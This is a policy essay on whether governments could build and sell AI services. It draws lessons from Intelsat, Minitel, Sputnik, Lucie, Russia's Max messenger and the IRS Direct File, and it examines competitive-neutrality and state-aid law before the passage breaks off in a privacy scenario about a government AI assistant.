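By the late 1990s Intelsat's managers agreed with their competitors that it should become a private company. They thought the intergovernmental process was too slow for a changing market, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would privatise.

Then, in March 2000, Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which tied Intelsat's American licences to a privatisation that met the law's conditions. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its assets to a private company, and the signatories received shares in it (U.S. Code's *Sec. 765g*).

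The ORBIT Act also required the company to sell shares to the public. It kept missing the deadline, and in August 2004 its board approved a sale to four private investors instead. Two months later, Congress added an alternative to the public share sale, according to the FCC. Most of the experts GAO interviewed thought foreign satellite markets had become more open, but gave more credit to world trade agreements than to the act.

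Intelsat bought its old competitor PanAmSat in 2006 and filed for bankruptcy in 2020 with about $15 billion of debt. The Luxembourg satellite company SES bought Intelsat in 2025. Intelsat's private owners had borrowed heavily, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence about how the public organisation would have fared.

The member governments kept a small body, ITSO, to make sure the company kept all countries connected and honoured its commitments to poorer ones. ITSO has had trouble protecting the orbital positions that the members had kept as their "common heritage". Its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* says that several had been lost. In one case, the national authority that had registered a position asked to cancel it four days before new protections took effect. ITSO was still reviewing its relationship with the company in May 2025 (*Contribution from the Director General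 on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025)).

### Inmarsat

Governments founded Inmarsat in July 1979 to improve communications at sea, especially for ships in distress. It worked much like Intelsat. Signatories invested and voted in proportion to their use, and COMSAT was again the largest investor, with 23% in 1996. Inmarsat later began to serve aircraft and planned to serve users on land. By 1996 it had 79 member countries and was the only global provider of mobile satellite services, though about 70% of its business was still maritime.

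Inmarsat also came closer than Intelsat to selling a consumer product. It set up an affiliate, ICO Global Communications, to offer handheld satellite phones. Inmarsat and its signatories owned much of the company, and American officials worried that they would use Inmarsat's income to subsidise it. ICO went bankrupt in August 1999, before its service began. Iridium, a private competitor, filed for bankruptcy the same month, so government ownership was probably not the main problem. Ordinary mobile phones had become cheap and popular while both companies were still building their networks.

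Inmarsat became a private company in April 1999. A small intergovernmental body, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), remained to oversee the company's distress service for ships. In 2018 the United Nations' shipping agency also approved Iridium, by then under new owners, to provide that service, and IMSO now oversees both companies.

This arrangement has held up better than Intelsat's, perhaps because the duty is specific. An inspector can test whether a distress call gets through, but it is much harder to judge whether a company treats poorer countries fairly. If governments privatised an AI project, they could more easily enforce a duty to keep a hospital system running than a promise to make AI benefit everyone.

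### Satellite circuits and AI models

Intelsat is good evidence that governments can jointly own a business, charge its users and share the proceeds without constant quarrels. An international AI project would also have to divide investment and votes among its members. Intelsat solved this problem by requiring members who used the network more to invest more, and by giving them more votes. It recalculated the shares every March, but an AI project would have to do so more often because use of AI can grow several times over in a year.

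The project would also need far more money than Intelsat earned. Intelsat's 1990 revenue was about $1.3 billion in today's money, which would have paid Anthropic's compute bill for less than four weeks in early 2026.

An AI model would also lose its value much faster than a satellite. A satellite can earn money for ten years or more, so $1 billion of satellites adds about $100 million a year to the charges. If an AI model cost $1 billion and customers left it for a better one after a year, the project would have to recover the full $1 billion in that year. Anthropic already depends on recent models for most of its revenue. A board that took 6 to 12 months to arrange a purchase, as Intelsat's normally did, could miss a whole generation of models.

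Intelsat's early success also depended on protection from competition that an AI project probably wouldn't have. Intelsat began before it had commercial rivals, and its members could keep new ones out by refusing them licences. An AI project would start with OpenAI and Anthropic already in the market, and people can switch to their products over the internet. It would be in a similar position to Intelsat in the 1990s, but without the satellites and customers Intelsat had by then. Forethought, which recommends Intelsat as a model for AGI, focuses on Intelsat's early years and doesn't examine the later decline in detail.

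Selling wholesale might still suit an AI project better than selling to the public. National agencies or telephone companies could buy access to the model and build services for their citizens, so the international body wouldn't need to run a popular app. Buyers would have to commit in advance, though, because Intelsat's members moved their calls to cables once cables became available. They should also pay for at least part of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it, to discourage the inflated forecasts that left so much of Intelsat's network idle.

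Neither organisation provides much evidence about how a service improves through use. Relaying calls did not make their satellites better, and Intelsat could improve its service by buying a better satellite from a manufacturer. A wholesale AI project would depend on its buyers for feedback, so it would need the same kind of contract clause as a project that sells through companies.

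## How have state-backed consumer internet services fared?

Intelsat sold circuits to telephone companies and never had to attract consumers. Governments have also backed online services for the public, and some have done much better than others.

| Service | Purpose | Builder and money | How it sought users | Income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitel (France, 1980) | Modernise telephones, rely less on American computing | State telephone operator | Free terminals | A share of what people paid per minute | Closed in 2012 |
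| Quaero (France and Germany, 2005) | Compete with Google | Companies and laboratories, with French state aid | Never opened a public search engine | None from the public | Ended in 2013 |
| Sputnik (Russia, 2014) | A state search engine | Rostelecom, the state telephone company | Publicity and local information | Too few users to earn much | Closed to the public in 2020 |
| Lucie (France, 2025) | An open model centred on French | Linagora and partners, with state support | An open trial | None | Withdrawn after two days |
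| Max (Russia, 2025) | A "national messenger" | VK, a company close to the Kremlin | Pre-installation and blocks on rivals | Free to use | About 90 million daily users |

### Minitel, a state network for private services

In the late 1970s France had fewer than 7 million telephone lines for 47 million people, and its leaders worried about American dominance in computing. A 1978 government report proposed a digital network on which businesses could offer their own services, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*. The state telephone operator tested its first terminals with 55 customers in Saint-Malo in July 1980 and began selling the service nationally in 1982.

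A new network needs services to attract users, but few businesses will build services for a network without users. The operator solved this problem by giving people the terminal, a small screen and keyboard that plugged into the telephone line, and by putting the telephone directory on it for free. France had 120,000 terminals at the end of 1983 and three million by 1988. By the end of 1999 there were almost nine million, including personal computers that could reach the network, and some 25 million people used them. About 10,000 companies ran the services, which numbered nearly 26,000 by 1996. The most profitable services were sex chats, but people also bought train tickets, did their banking and ordered groceries.

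The operator also handled the billing, through a system called Kiosk. Someone who wanted the railway's service typed 3615 SNCF, and the per-minute charge appeared on the household's telephone bill. In 1988 an hour cost about $10, of which the operator kept roughly $3.33 and passed $6.67 to the service provider. A small business could therefore earn money from its first caller without taking card payments or collecting debts.

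It is less clear how soon the operator got its money back. By its own account, it spent 8 billion francs on terminals in the first eight years and made a profit of 3.5 billion after paying the service providers. If that profit left out the cost of the terminals, Minitel hadn't yet covered that cost, even with the 500 million francs a year saved by printing fewer directories. Eight years of those savings would have brought the total to at most 7.5 billion.

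Britain's Prestel and Germany's BTX used similar technology and did much worse. Prestel had around 95,500 terminals at its peak, about a thirtieth of the French number in 1988. IEEE Spectrum attributes this largely to centralisation, because the British Post Office kept all of Prestel's content on its own computers, while French providers could run their services on any machine. That probably explains why France had so many more services, but its free terminals may explain the number of users just as well, since the British and Germans had to pay for their equipment. The Belgian public rarely used their country's version of Minitel, which had expensive terminals and high charges.

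### Why Minitel missed the web

Minitel's operator could correct mistakes quickly. In late 1984 it added a feature that saved the last page a person had visited, and dropped it soon after people returned some 3,000 terminals in protest. In June 1985 a surge of calls exposed a software bug that disrupted the service for two weeks. The operator then moved business customers' traffic away from Minitel traffic.

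The basic design was much harder to change. A terminal showed only text and simple block graphics, and it received data at 1,200 bits a second. A good home modem of the mid-1990s was 24 times as fast, but the operator couldn't speed up millions of terminals without replacing them. The network was just as hard to change, because Kiosk could charge by the minute only if all traffic passed through the operator's own network. The state also had to approve every computer that offered a service, whereas anyone could connect a server to the web and open a site without permission.

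The operator, by then called France Télécom, had little financial reason to move on from Minitel quickly. Minitel use peaked in 1993, but the system still brought in €832 million in 1998. Service providers received €521 million and France Télécom kept the other €311 million. Private companies also protect profitable old products, so this mistake wasn't unique to governments. France Télécom shut Minitel down on 30 June 2012.

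Minitel's division of labour suited the technology of the 1980s. The state ran the wires, terminals and billing, which could stay the same for years, while private companies ran the services, which had to change with what people wanted. A public AI project that built its own model would reverse this division, because the state would be responsible for the part that goes out of date fastest.

### Quaero and Sputnik

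In April 2005 the French president, Jacques Chirac, and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, announced Quaero (Latin for "I seek") as a European answer to Google. The partners couldn't agree on what to build. The French side, led by the electronics company Thomson, wanted to search pictures, sound and video. Many of the Germans preferred to work on text and disliked defining the project by opposition to Google. Germany left around the end of 2006 and started its own research programme, Theseus, with up to €120 million of public money, to work on software to sort information by meaning. Neither programme produced a popular search engine.

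France needed the European Commission's approval to subsidise Quaero, and got it in March 2008, almost three years after the project was announced. The Commission allowed €99 million towards a programme that would cost €199 million. Two months earlier, the French government had decided to merge the agency it set up in 2005 to fund such projects into another one. Quaero's entire budget was less than Google spent on research and development in an average six weeks of 2008.

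Quaero paid for useful work on speech recognition, translation and image search, some of which went into its members' products. As a research programme it was fairly ordinary. It looks like a failure mainly because politicians had promised a competitor to Google, and Quaero never released a public search engine.

Rostelecom, the Russian state telephone company, launched a search engine called Sputnik in May 2014, having reportedly spent about $20 million on it by the previous autumn. Two million people visited in the first week, but Sputnik's share of Russian search traffic that week was 0.01%, compared with 62% for Yandex and 28% for Google. At its peak in February 2016, Sputnik recorded 11,000 hits, compared with 121 million for Yandex. With so little traffic, Rostelecom had almost no click data to learn from, and it closed Sputnik to the public in 2020.

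State ownership probably wasn't the main reason Sputnik failed. Russians who wanted a Russian search engine already had Yandex, which had been running since 1997. Cliqz, a private German search engine, shut down the same year as Sputnik.

### Lucie's two days in public

Lucie is the closest of these cases to a public AI assistant. Linagora, a French software company, developed it with public research bodies. GENCI, the national supercomputing agency, presents it in *Lucie-7B* (2025) as one of the large projects it supported. The state also helped fund it through its France 2030 investment plan. The chatbot opened on 23 January 2025 for a trial that was meant to last one month, according to Le Bonbon's *Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025). Linagora closed it two days later.

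By then, people had shared Lucie's worst answers widely on social media. It multiplied 5 by (3 + 2) and got 17, and it recommended cow's eggs as a nutritious food, as Guy reported in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* (2025). Linagora apologised for releasing the chatbot too early and for not explaining its limits. It planned to test the next version privately first.

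Linagora had opened Lucie to the public partly to collect examples for teaching it to follow instructions (Sugy, 2025, *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*). It was therefore trying to start the same kind of user feedback loop that OpenAI has. In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) write that they never set out to build an all-purpose assistant like ChatGPT and lacked the resources to collect the human feedback for one. But the public could already use ChatGPT for free, and judged Lucie as an assistant anyway. Many visitors tried to make it look silly, and their questions would have been poor training data for a model meant to help schools.

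Lucie lacked computing power as well as feedback. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 3.1 trillion tokens, so its main training run took roughly 0.13 × 10²⁴ operations, about 160 times fewer than GPT-4's. More users could have improved the style of its answers, but they couldn't have made up for the smaller training run. Linagora could also have found mistakes this common without the public's help. If a model gets one simple sum in ten wrong, 30 test questions are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

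Lucie also embarrassed the French government, which didn't run it. An education ministry account on X had promoted the chatbot, saying Linagora would adapt it for schools later that year, although Sugy reports that the ministry wasn't yet part of the project. The public may be much less patient with an early release that a government has endorsed than with one from a start-up.

### Max and the effect of compulsion

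VK, the Russian technology group that makes the messaging app Max, is run by the son of one of President Putin's deputy chiefs of staff, according to ua.news' *Russia claimed to have attracted 140 million users*. VK began testing the app in March 2025, and the state drove its growth. InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026) lists the main steps. From September 2025, every smartphone and tablet sold in Russia had to come with Max installed. The authorities blocked WhatsApp in February 2026 and started blocking Telegram on a large scale in March. People also increasingly need Max to use government services, even to enrol a child in school.

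| Date | Registered users | Daily users | Daily users as a share | Recent measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 55 million | 22.1 million | 40% | Compulsory pre-installation |
| March 2026 | 100 million | 70.5 million | 71% | Blocks on WhatsApp and Telegram |
| October 2026 | 130 million | 90 million | 69% | Use in schools' distance teaching; no mobile data charges for core functions |

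The November figures come from a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *Rusko šmíruje, jak může*. For October, the prime minister gave the number of registrations (Ведомости's *Мишустин*, 2026), and Max gave its daily audience in a press release, which Белкин relayed in *Мессенджер MAX установил очередной рекорд* (2026). There is no independent count, so VK or the government may be exaggerating.

If the figures are roughly right, pre-installation put Max on many phones but didn't get most people to use it every day. Daily use more than tripled over the following winter, as the main alternatives disappeared. An official at Tatarstan's digital ministry told Вечерняя Казань that Max owed its popularity to the restrictions on other messengers, though he added that so many people wouldn't use a thoroughly inconvenient app (*В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров*, 2026).

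Comparing Max with VK's earlier messengers makes the effect of compulsion clearer. VK launched TamTam in 2017, and more than four years later the Android version had just over 10 million downloads. Another VK messenger, released in 2022, also struggled against foreign apps. Max reuses some of TamTam's code, so better technology is unlikely to explain most of the difference in uptake.

Even this much pressure hasn't made people give up the alternatives. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes a Russian interior designer who reaches WhatsApp through a virtual private network and keeps a second phone for messages from clients. VK also depends on companies outside Russia's control. In June 2026 Apple removed Max from its store and stopped delivering its call and message alerts to iPhones, as The Moscow Times reported in *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From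 App Store* (2026).

Forcing people to use an AI service would give the project plenty of conversations but less useful feedback. Users may still rephrase a question or complain, but how much they use the service is a much poorer measure of its quality when they can't leave. Max also gives people access to GigaChat, an AI model from the state-controlled Sberbank, but Max's audience figures don't show how many of them use GigaChat or whether they like it.

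### What separated the successes from the failures

| Service | Control of distribution | Quality against rivals | Speed of revision | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitel | Strong: the state owned the telephone network | Few rivals in French homes before the web | Fast for services, slow for terminals and network | Slight |
| Quaero | None | No public product to compare | Almost three years to approve the aid | None |
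| Sputnik | Weak | Russians preferred Yandex and Google | Didn't catch up in six years | None for the public |
| Lucie | None | Far behind ChatGPT | Withdrawn in two days | None |
| Max | Very strong | Hard to judge with rivals blocked | Regular updates | Strong |

Only Minitel and Max, the two services whose backers controlled distribution, became popular, and only Max needed strong compulsion. Minitel users faced some pressure, since the state eventually required Minitel for university registration, and people who took a terminal stopped receiving the printed list of private telephone numbers. But people chose to spend hours in its chat rooms, and paid by the minute.

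A democratic government couldn't block ChatGPT and Claude as Russia blocked WhatsApp, and it has no telephone monopoly to deliver an assistant through. Like the Russian state search engine Sputnik, its assistant would face good competitors that people could easily use instead. It would have to be about as good as they are or offer something they don't, such as reliable help with official forms, and it would need new versions every few months.

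The five well-known cases are also a biased sample, because journalists write about failures such as a president's challenge to Google but soon take working public services for granted. Most private search engines and messengers fail too, but parliaments don't usually investigate how the money was spent.

Brazil's Pix, an instant payment system that the central bank launched in November 2020, is a good counterexample. More than 150 million people have used it. It is free for individuals, who can still pay by card or in cash, but the central bank required banks with more than 500,000 customer accounts to offer it in their apps. As with Minitel, the state ran the shared system and left much of what customers saw to private companies.

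Pix and Minitel both made it very easy for people to try something new. Some people who wouldn't otherwise switch to a service will stay with it once they have tried it, as Allcott and colleagues found in their experiment with Bing. A government could also offer a public assistant through services people already use, such as a tax website or a library, without making them keep it. That would have helped Sputnik more than Lucie, because people who tried Lucie saw straight away how bad it was.

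## May a government project sell AI in competition with private firms?

A government would be tempted to use public money to help its AI assistant compete with ChatGPT and Claude. Most rich countries let the state run a business, but many limit the help it may give that business. These limits are based on competitive neutrality, the principle that state ownership should not give a business an advantage over private rivals.

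Public ownership can give a seller advantages over private firms. A government body may not have to pay tax on its profits. Lenders charge it less interest because they expect the government to repay its debts. It may use a public supercomputer for free, and lawmakers may exempt it from rules that bind its rivals, as many did for Intelsat. It can also keep operating at a loss for as long as the government covers the losses, whereas a private company would eventually go bankrupt.

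Public ownership also has costs. The Australian Government Competitive Neutrality Complaints Office calculated in *Australia Post* (2024) that the state-owned postal company saved at least A$1.2 million in a year because lenders trusted its owner. In the same year, the company spent about A$442 million on loss-making services that the law requires it to provide. A public AI project might likewise have to serve small language groups that a private company could ignore.

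### The OECD's principles and Australia's complaints office

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on competitive neutrality in May 2021. *EU's adherence to OECD Council Recommendations in the area of Competition Policy* (Council of the European Union, 2025) reproduces the text. The OECD advises governments to apply the same competition and bankruptcy rules to public and private sellers, and to avoid giving favoured firms cheap loans, tax breaks or goods below market prices. It also advises against giving any seller the final say in regulating a market where it competes. Under the Recommendation, if a government pays a seller to provide a public service, the payment should match the value of the service, and separate accounts should show that the money doesn't subsidise other products.

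The Recommendation is not legally binding, and it allows exceptions for "overriding Public Policy Objectives". A government could easily claim that national security or independence from American companies is such an objective. The exception should still be public, proportionate and regularly reviewed.

Since 1996, Australia has had a working policy for government activities that compete with private firms. It covers an activity that charges users, has actual or potential competitors, and gives its managers some freedom over supply and prices. A free assistant would therefore probably fall outside the policy, even if it took millions of users from private companies. A service that charges must set prices that reflect its full costs, including a commercial return on the money invested in it. The complaints office suggests a target return of the government's long-term borrowing rate plus 3,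 5 or 7 percentage points, depending on the risk.

In one Australian case, PETNET, a company owned by the national nuclear science agency, made a short-lived radioactive drug that helps doctors find cancers on scans. It won a contract to supply public hospitals in New South Wales. Cyclopharm, a private rival, complained in August 2011 that taxpayers were subsidising PETNET's prices.

In *PETNET Australia* (2012), the Australian Government Competitive Neutrality Complaints Office rejected part of the complaint. It found that PETNET's payments to its parent agency for services, at cost plus 18%, were acceptable. It also found that a low price on one product was not in itself a breach, since private companies also sell some things at a loss. But the agency had put A$17.2 million into PETNET, and its own forecasts implied a return of 5.3% a year over 10 years, or 9.2% over 15, against a target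 of 13.8%. The office concluded that PETNET's business plan broke competitive neutrality policy, even though the company had barely started trading.

The office could only advise PETNET to change its plan, because the government doesn't have to accept the office's findings (Productivity Commission, *Competitive neutrality complaints*). Cyclopharm complained about PETNET's prices again in 2013. The office had also found that NBN Co, the state company building a national broadband network, was in breach because it expected a return of only 7%, but the government went on building the network (Productivity Commission 2011).

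Slow investigations would be another problem in AI. The PETNET investigation took about seven months, and the Australia Post investigation took 32 months. The AI model that prompted a complaint would probably be obsolete by the end of an investigation that long.

### What a million tokens would cost

Full-cost pricing makes a large difference in AI because computers and research cost so much. In an invented example, a public project serves its model on computers that cost $1 billion and last five years. They process 100 trillion tokens a year, and electricity and staff cost $100 million. To recover the price of the computers with a return, the project must earn this much from them every year:

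```
yearly payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)
```

Here *r* is the yearly return and *n* is the number of years. A government that borrows at 4% needs about $225 million a year. At 11%, which adds Australia's 7-point margin for high risk, the payment is about $271 million. The last row of the table adds $500 million a year for developing new models.

| Costs included in the price | Yearly cost | Price per million tokens |
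|---|---|---|
| Electricity and staff only | $100 million | $1.00 |
| Also computers, at the government's 4% | $325 million | $3.25 |
| Also computers, at a market return of 11% | $371 million | $3.71 |
| Also computers at 11%, and model development | $871 million | $8.71 |

Cheap credit lowers the price by 46 cents, while free computers lower it by $2.71. Leaving research costs out of the price lowers it by another $5. Serving made up only a small part of Anthropic's prices in early 2026, so a public seller that charged only for serving could easily undercut Anthropic.

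The hardest accounting question is therefore how much of the research cost users should pay. A project that trained its model for scientists could argue that selling it to the public added almost nothing to that cost. Anthropic would reply that it has no science budget to pay for developing Claude. Regulators would have to decide what share of the research cost is fair to charge users, and their decision could change the price more than any tax exemption.

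These prices also assume that the computers are always busy. If customers used only half the capacity and yearly costs stayed the same, the full price would double to $17.42. A rule requiring the project to charge that price would drive away more customers, so a public service that sold badly would have trouble recovering without a subsidy.

### A subsidised assistant under EU law

EU law is stricter than the OECD's advice because the European Commission can block payments and order a company to return them. Article 107 of the EU's main treaty restricts state aid, which broadly means a member state using public resources to give selected businesses an advantage that could distort competition and affect trade between member states. Any body that offers goods or services on a market can count as a business, including part of a government.

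Suppose one member state launches an assistant that costs €100 million a year to run. Subscribers pay €20 million and the government covers the other €80 million. The €80 million looks like state aid, since the assistant competes across borders with ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat. If the money came directly from the EU budget and no national government controlled it, the state-aid rules would generally not apply.

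The government could argue that a private investor would have made the same payment. This test considers only the financial return expected from what the government knew when it invested, so national independence or help for poorer citizens can't make up for a bad investment. A project can pass despite early losses, since private investors covered Anthropic's, but a plan to lose €80 million every year with no later profit would fail. The best evidence would be private investors putting in similar sums on the same terms.

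The government could also call the €80 million payment for a public service. In 2003, in a case about a subsidised German bus company called Altmark, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a payment is not aid if it meets four conditions:

1. The seller has a clearly defined public service to perform.
2. The government sets out in advance how it will calculate the payment.
3. The payment covers no more than the cost of the service, minus the income from it, plus a reasonable profit.
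4. The government chooses the seller by a competitive tender, or bases the payment on the costs of a typical, well-run company.

A general assistant would probably not meet the first condition. The Commission doubts that a government needs to pay for something the market already provides well, and anyone can use ChatGPT for free. A government could more easily defend paying for an assistant that helps with official forms or answers well in Maltese or Irish.

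The third condition limits how much the government can pay. Suppose that the official-forms service accounts for €30 million of the costs and €5 million of the income, and that a reasonable profit is €2 million. The government could then pay up to €27 million for the service. The remaining €53 million of the subsidy would need another justification.

The fourth condition is hard to meet because few companies offer a comparable service, and their costs change quickly. A government that can't meet it may still use Article 106(2), which makes an exception for "services of general economic interest", such as rural post and local buses. The Commission must usually approve the payment and check that it is proportionate. The Commission can also approve aid for research under Article 107(3), as it eventually did for Quaero.

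If a government pays aid before getting the approval it needs, the Commission can make the recipient repay the money with interest, and it can open such a case up to ten years later. A project that had already spent the money on chips might not survive having to repay it.

Publishing a model for free is much safer than selling access to it. The Commission generally treats independent public research as non-economic, including when researchers share their results or software openly. A public laboratory could therefore publish a model's weights with little difficulty, but it would need to keep separate accounts if it also sold access to the model.

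### What an American agency would need

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's state-aid rules. When private power companies tried to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority from competing with them, the Supreme Court held in 1939 that they had no legal right to be free from competition. The main federal limits are the laws that control what agencies may do and spend.

An agency first needs legal authority to run the service. A 1952 law generally lets agencies charge fees for services, but they need Congress's permission to keep the money. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also bars agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation to act for them unless a law specifically authorizes it. Congress can grant all of these powers and could add a tax exemption.

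Circular A-76, a White House policy from 1966, favors buying commercial services from private companies. It mainly covers work that agencies need for themselves, such as cleaning or computer maintenance. It sets rules for comparing the cost of using agency staff with the cost of hiring a contractor, though Congress has blocked new comparisons for years. Officials could cite the policy against a public AI assistant, but a president could change it and Congress could override it.

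Antitrust law may not restrain a federal seller either. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that companies couldn't sue the US Postal Service under antitrust law, because the service was part of the government. Two years later, Congress applied that law to the Postal Service's competitive products, such as parcel delivery, and required their prices to cover their costs and an amount equivalent to federal income tax. Congress can therefore legislate a form of competitive neutrality, but it has done so for particular bodies and would have to decide whether to do the same for AI.

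### Direct File

Direct File, a free online service from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for preparing and filing tax returns, competed with private software such as TurboTax. Congress funded a study of such a service in 2022, and the IRS opened a pilot in 12 states in 2024. That May, the IRS announced that Direct File would be permanent. The service covered 25 states in 2025, and the government suspended it that October.

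| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who could probably use it | 19 million | 32 million |
| Registered users | 423,000 | 751,000 |
| Accepted returns | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Reported cost per accepted return | $226 | $138 |

The eligibility and registration figures come from TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the IRS's official watchdog. The other figures come from the Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025), which argued for closing Direct File.

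In 2025, 94% of people who filed through Direct File and answered a survey rated it "excellent" or "above average", according to Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025). The IRS didn't survey the 59% of registered users who didn't file through it, so the rating is weak evidence of what they thought. Some of them had tax affairs too complicated for the service or lived in a state it didn't cover.

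The costs are also disputed. The Treasury's figure of $138 per return is based on a total of at least $41 million. TIGTA counted $16.2 million, or about $55 per return, but only from October 2024 through May 2025, so its total probably leaves out earlier work for the same tax season. Both totals omit some help from other IRS staff.

Either way, much of the cost per return came from having few users. Before the launch, the IRS had estimated that a simple version would cost $64.3 million a year for 5 million filers and $103.6 million for 10 million, which implies a fixed cost of about $25 million plus $7.86 per filer. With only 296,531 filers, the same formula gives about $92 per return, compared with $12.86 for 5 million. Merici Vinton, a former deputy head of the programme, therefore had a reasonable point when she told Nextgov/FCW that it was "killed before hitting scale" (*IRS returns to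 relying on tax prep companies for free filing options*, 2025). However, less than 1% of eligible people used the programme in its second year, and nobody knows whether it would have reached 5 million.

Private tax companies had opposed a government service for two decades. They spent more than $39 million lobbying on free filing between 2006 and 2023, according to an Associated Press report cited in Money Digest's *The Easy Tax Filing System The IRS Is Getting Rid Of*. Under a 2002 agreement, several companies offered free software to people on lower incomes through a programme called Free File, and the IRS promised not to build its own. The IRS did not drop that promise until the end of 2019. In 2025, Free File reached 2.7 million of about 98 million eligible taxpayers, which is under 3% but a higher share than Direct File reached.

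Republican legislators also attacked Direct File, as Accounting Today's *IRS ends Direct File program* reports. They had reasons besides helping the industry. *Goodbye and Good Riddance to Direct File*, by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that the program's benefits never outweighed its costs. In a 2023 survey, 48% of taxpayers with simple returns said they would keep their usual software if it were free, 15% would choose a government filing tool, and 37% wanted the IRS to fill in the return for them.

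The service lost support before anyone changed the law. In February 2025 Elon Musk, then an adviser to the president, posted that the team behind it had been "deleted", and use fell. In mid-March, during the tax season, officials told the team to stop development.

A public AI assistant would face richer opponents than the tax companies. It would also find it harder to offer something the market doesn't, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing, while many Americans pay to file their taxes. If its funding depended on a supportive administration, a new president could end it.

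### Selling abroad and international organisations

Trade agreements put few limits on a public AI service that sells only at home. The World Trade Organization's main subsidy rules cover goods, not services. The CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, requires large state enterprises to buy and sell on commercial terms and restricts subsidies that harm other members. But its subsidy rules largely exempt services that a state enterprise supplies within its own country.

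Exports are riskier than domestic sales. Since 2023 the European Commission has had the power to investigate subsidies from non-EU governments that distort competition in the EU. If the US government sold a subsidized AI assistant cheaply in Germany, it could face an investigation even if Congress had approved the subsidy.

If several governments founded an international organisation to sell AI, its treaty would set most of its rules, and agreements with host countries could exempt it from tax and lawsuits. Intelsat had such privileges. An AI project might get fewer today, because the US Supreme Court held in 2019 that international organisations generally have only the immunity that foreign governments have, which doesn't cover many commercial activities. A treaty could still grant more immunity.

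The EU's Court of Justice found that competition law did not cover the activities it examined at Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental body for air traffic, because they were not economic. A body that sold AI subscriptions would find that much harder to argue. Its founders could avoid years of litigation by writing competition rules into its treaty, including a payment in place of tax and an independent judge for complaints.

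### Would a public competitor help?

Supporters argue that a public option, a government service offered alongside private ones, can discipline private companies. Customers can switch to it if a company charges too much or treats them badly, and this pressure may benefit even people who never use the public service. Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott make the general case in *The Public Option* (2019).

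Franklin Roosevelt hoped that public electricity would give Americans a "yardstick" for judging private companies' prices. The companies objected that the comparison was unfair because the Tennessee Valley Authority had cheap capital and paid no federal income tax. The same objection would apply to a public AI assistant that could charge $1 per million tokens because taxpayers had bought its computers. Its price would be a fair yardstick only if it included the full cost of the service, including the computers.

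Competition and open models are already pushing AI prices down, so the case for using a public seller to lower them further is fairly weak at present. It would be stronger if two or three companies came to control the market, or if they stopped selling their best models.

Adam Thierer opposes government ownership altogether. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition between firms reveals which ideas work, and that officials would replace it with political choices. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. But he argues mainly against nationalisation and government stakes in AI companies. A public competitor would leave private firms free to try other ideas, though it would do more harm if its subsidies discouraged them from investing.

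Critics also object that the state would oversee its own competitors. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a government can't credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless it firmly separates these roles. If CAISI tested both a government model and its private competitors, for example, the companies would have good reason to doubt the results.

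Kalash proposes that an independent fund hold any public stake in an AI company, and that the ministries that regulate or buy AI have no control over it. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the finance ministry would still want the public company to succeed. EU law already forbids the most direct form of the conflict. In 1991 the Court of Justice ruled that Belgium couldn't let its state telephone company, which sold telephones, decide which rival telephones met the technical standards.

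### Forbidden, conditional or blocked in practice

The table applies these rules to four plans for a national AI project. It assumes that no special law yet covers the American project.

| Plan | European Union | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at full cost with a market return | Allowed | Conditional: Congress must let the project keep its income | Allowed |
| Sell below cost for years | Forbidden without a valid exception or approval | Conditional: Congress must keep paying | Breaches policy, but the government may continue |
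| Offer a free general assistant | Probably needs approval | Conditional: Congress must keep paying | Probably outside the policy |
| Let the seller decide which rivals may enter | Forbidden | No general ban, but Congress would have to grant the power | Breaches policy |

In Europe, a subsidised assistant could wait a year or more for approval, and its model would fall behind in that time. In the United States, Congress could legally create one quickly, but rivals that opposed the legislation could keep lobbying against the service every year. Promising to set prices that cover the service's full costs would weaken their case, but it would also give up most of the advantage of public funding.

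## Would people trust an AI assistant run by a government?

The US government opened an AI assistant, America.gov, to the public on 29 September 2026. It answers questions about passports, benefits and other federal services, using information from about 29,000 government websites, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. People can use it without an account, and the government promises in the site's privacy policy not to keep their messages, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*.

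That promise should make people more willing to ask about a debt or an illness, but it also leaves the government with almost nothing to train a model on. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes plans for the site to handle forms, applications and renewals from 2027, and the promise will be harder to keep then. A presidential order also ties America.gov to Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. Engadget points out that the site doesn't explain how its privacy promises fit with tasks that depend on personal data.

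### One conversation under American law

Suppose a later version of the assistant keeps conversations. A woman signs in, asks whether she qualifies for disability benefits and mentions that she has depression. She then asks for help with a letter to a newspaper attacking the president's cuts to those benefits. She corrects the assistant several times, so the developers would want to train on the conversation.

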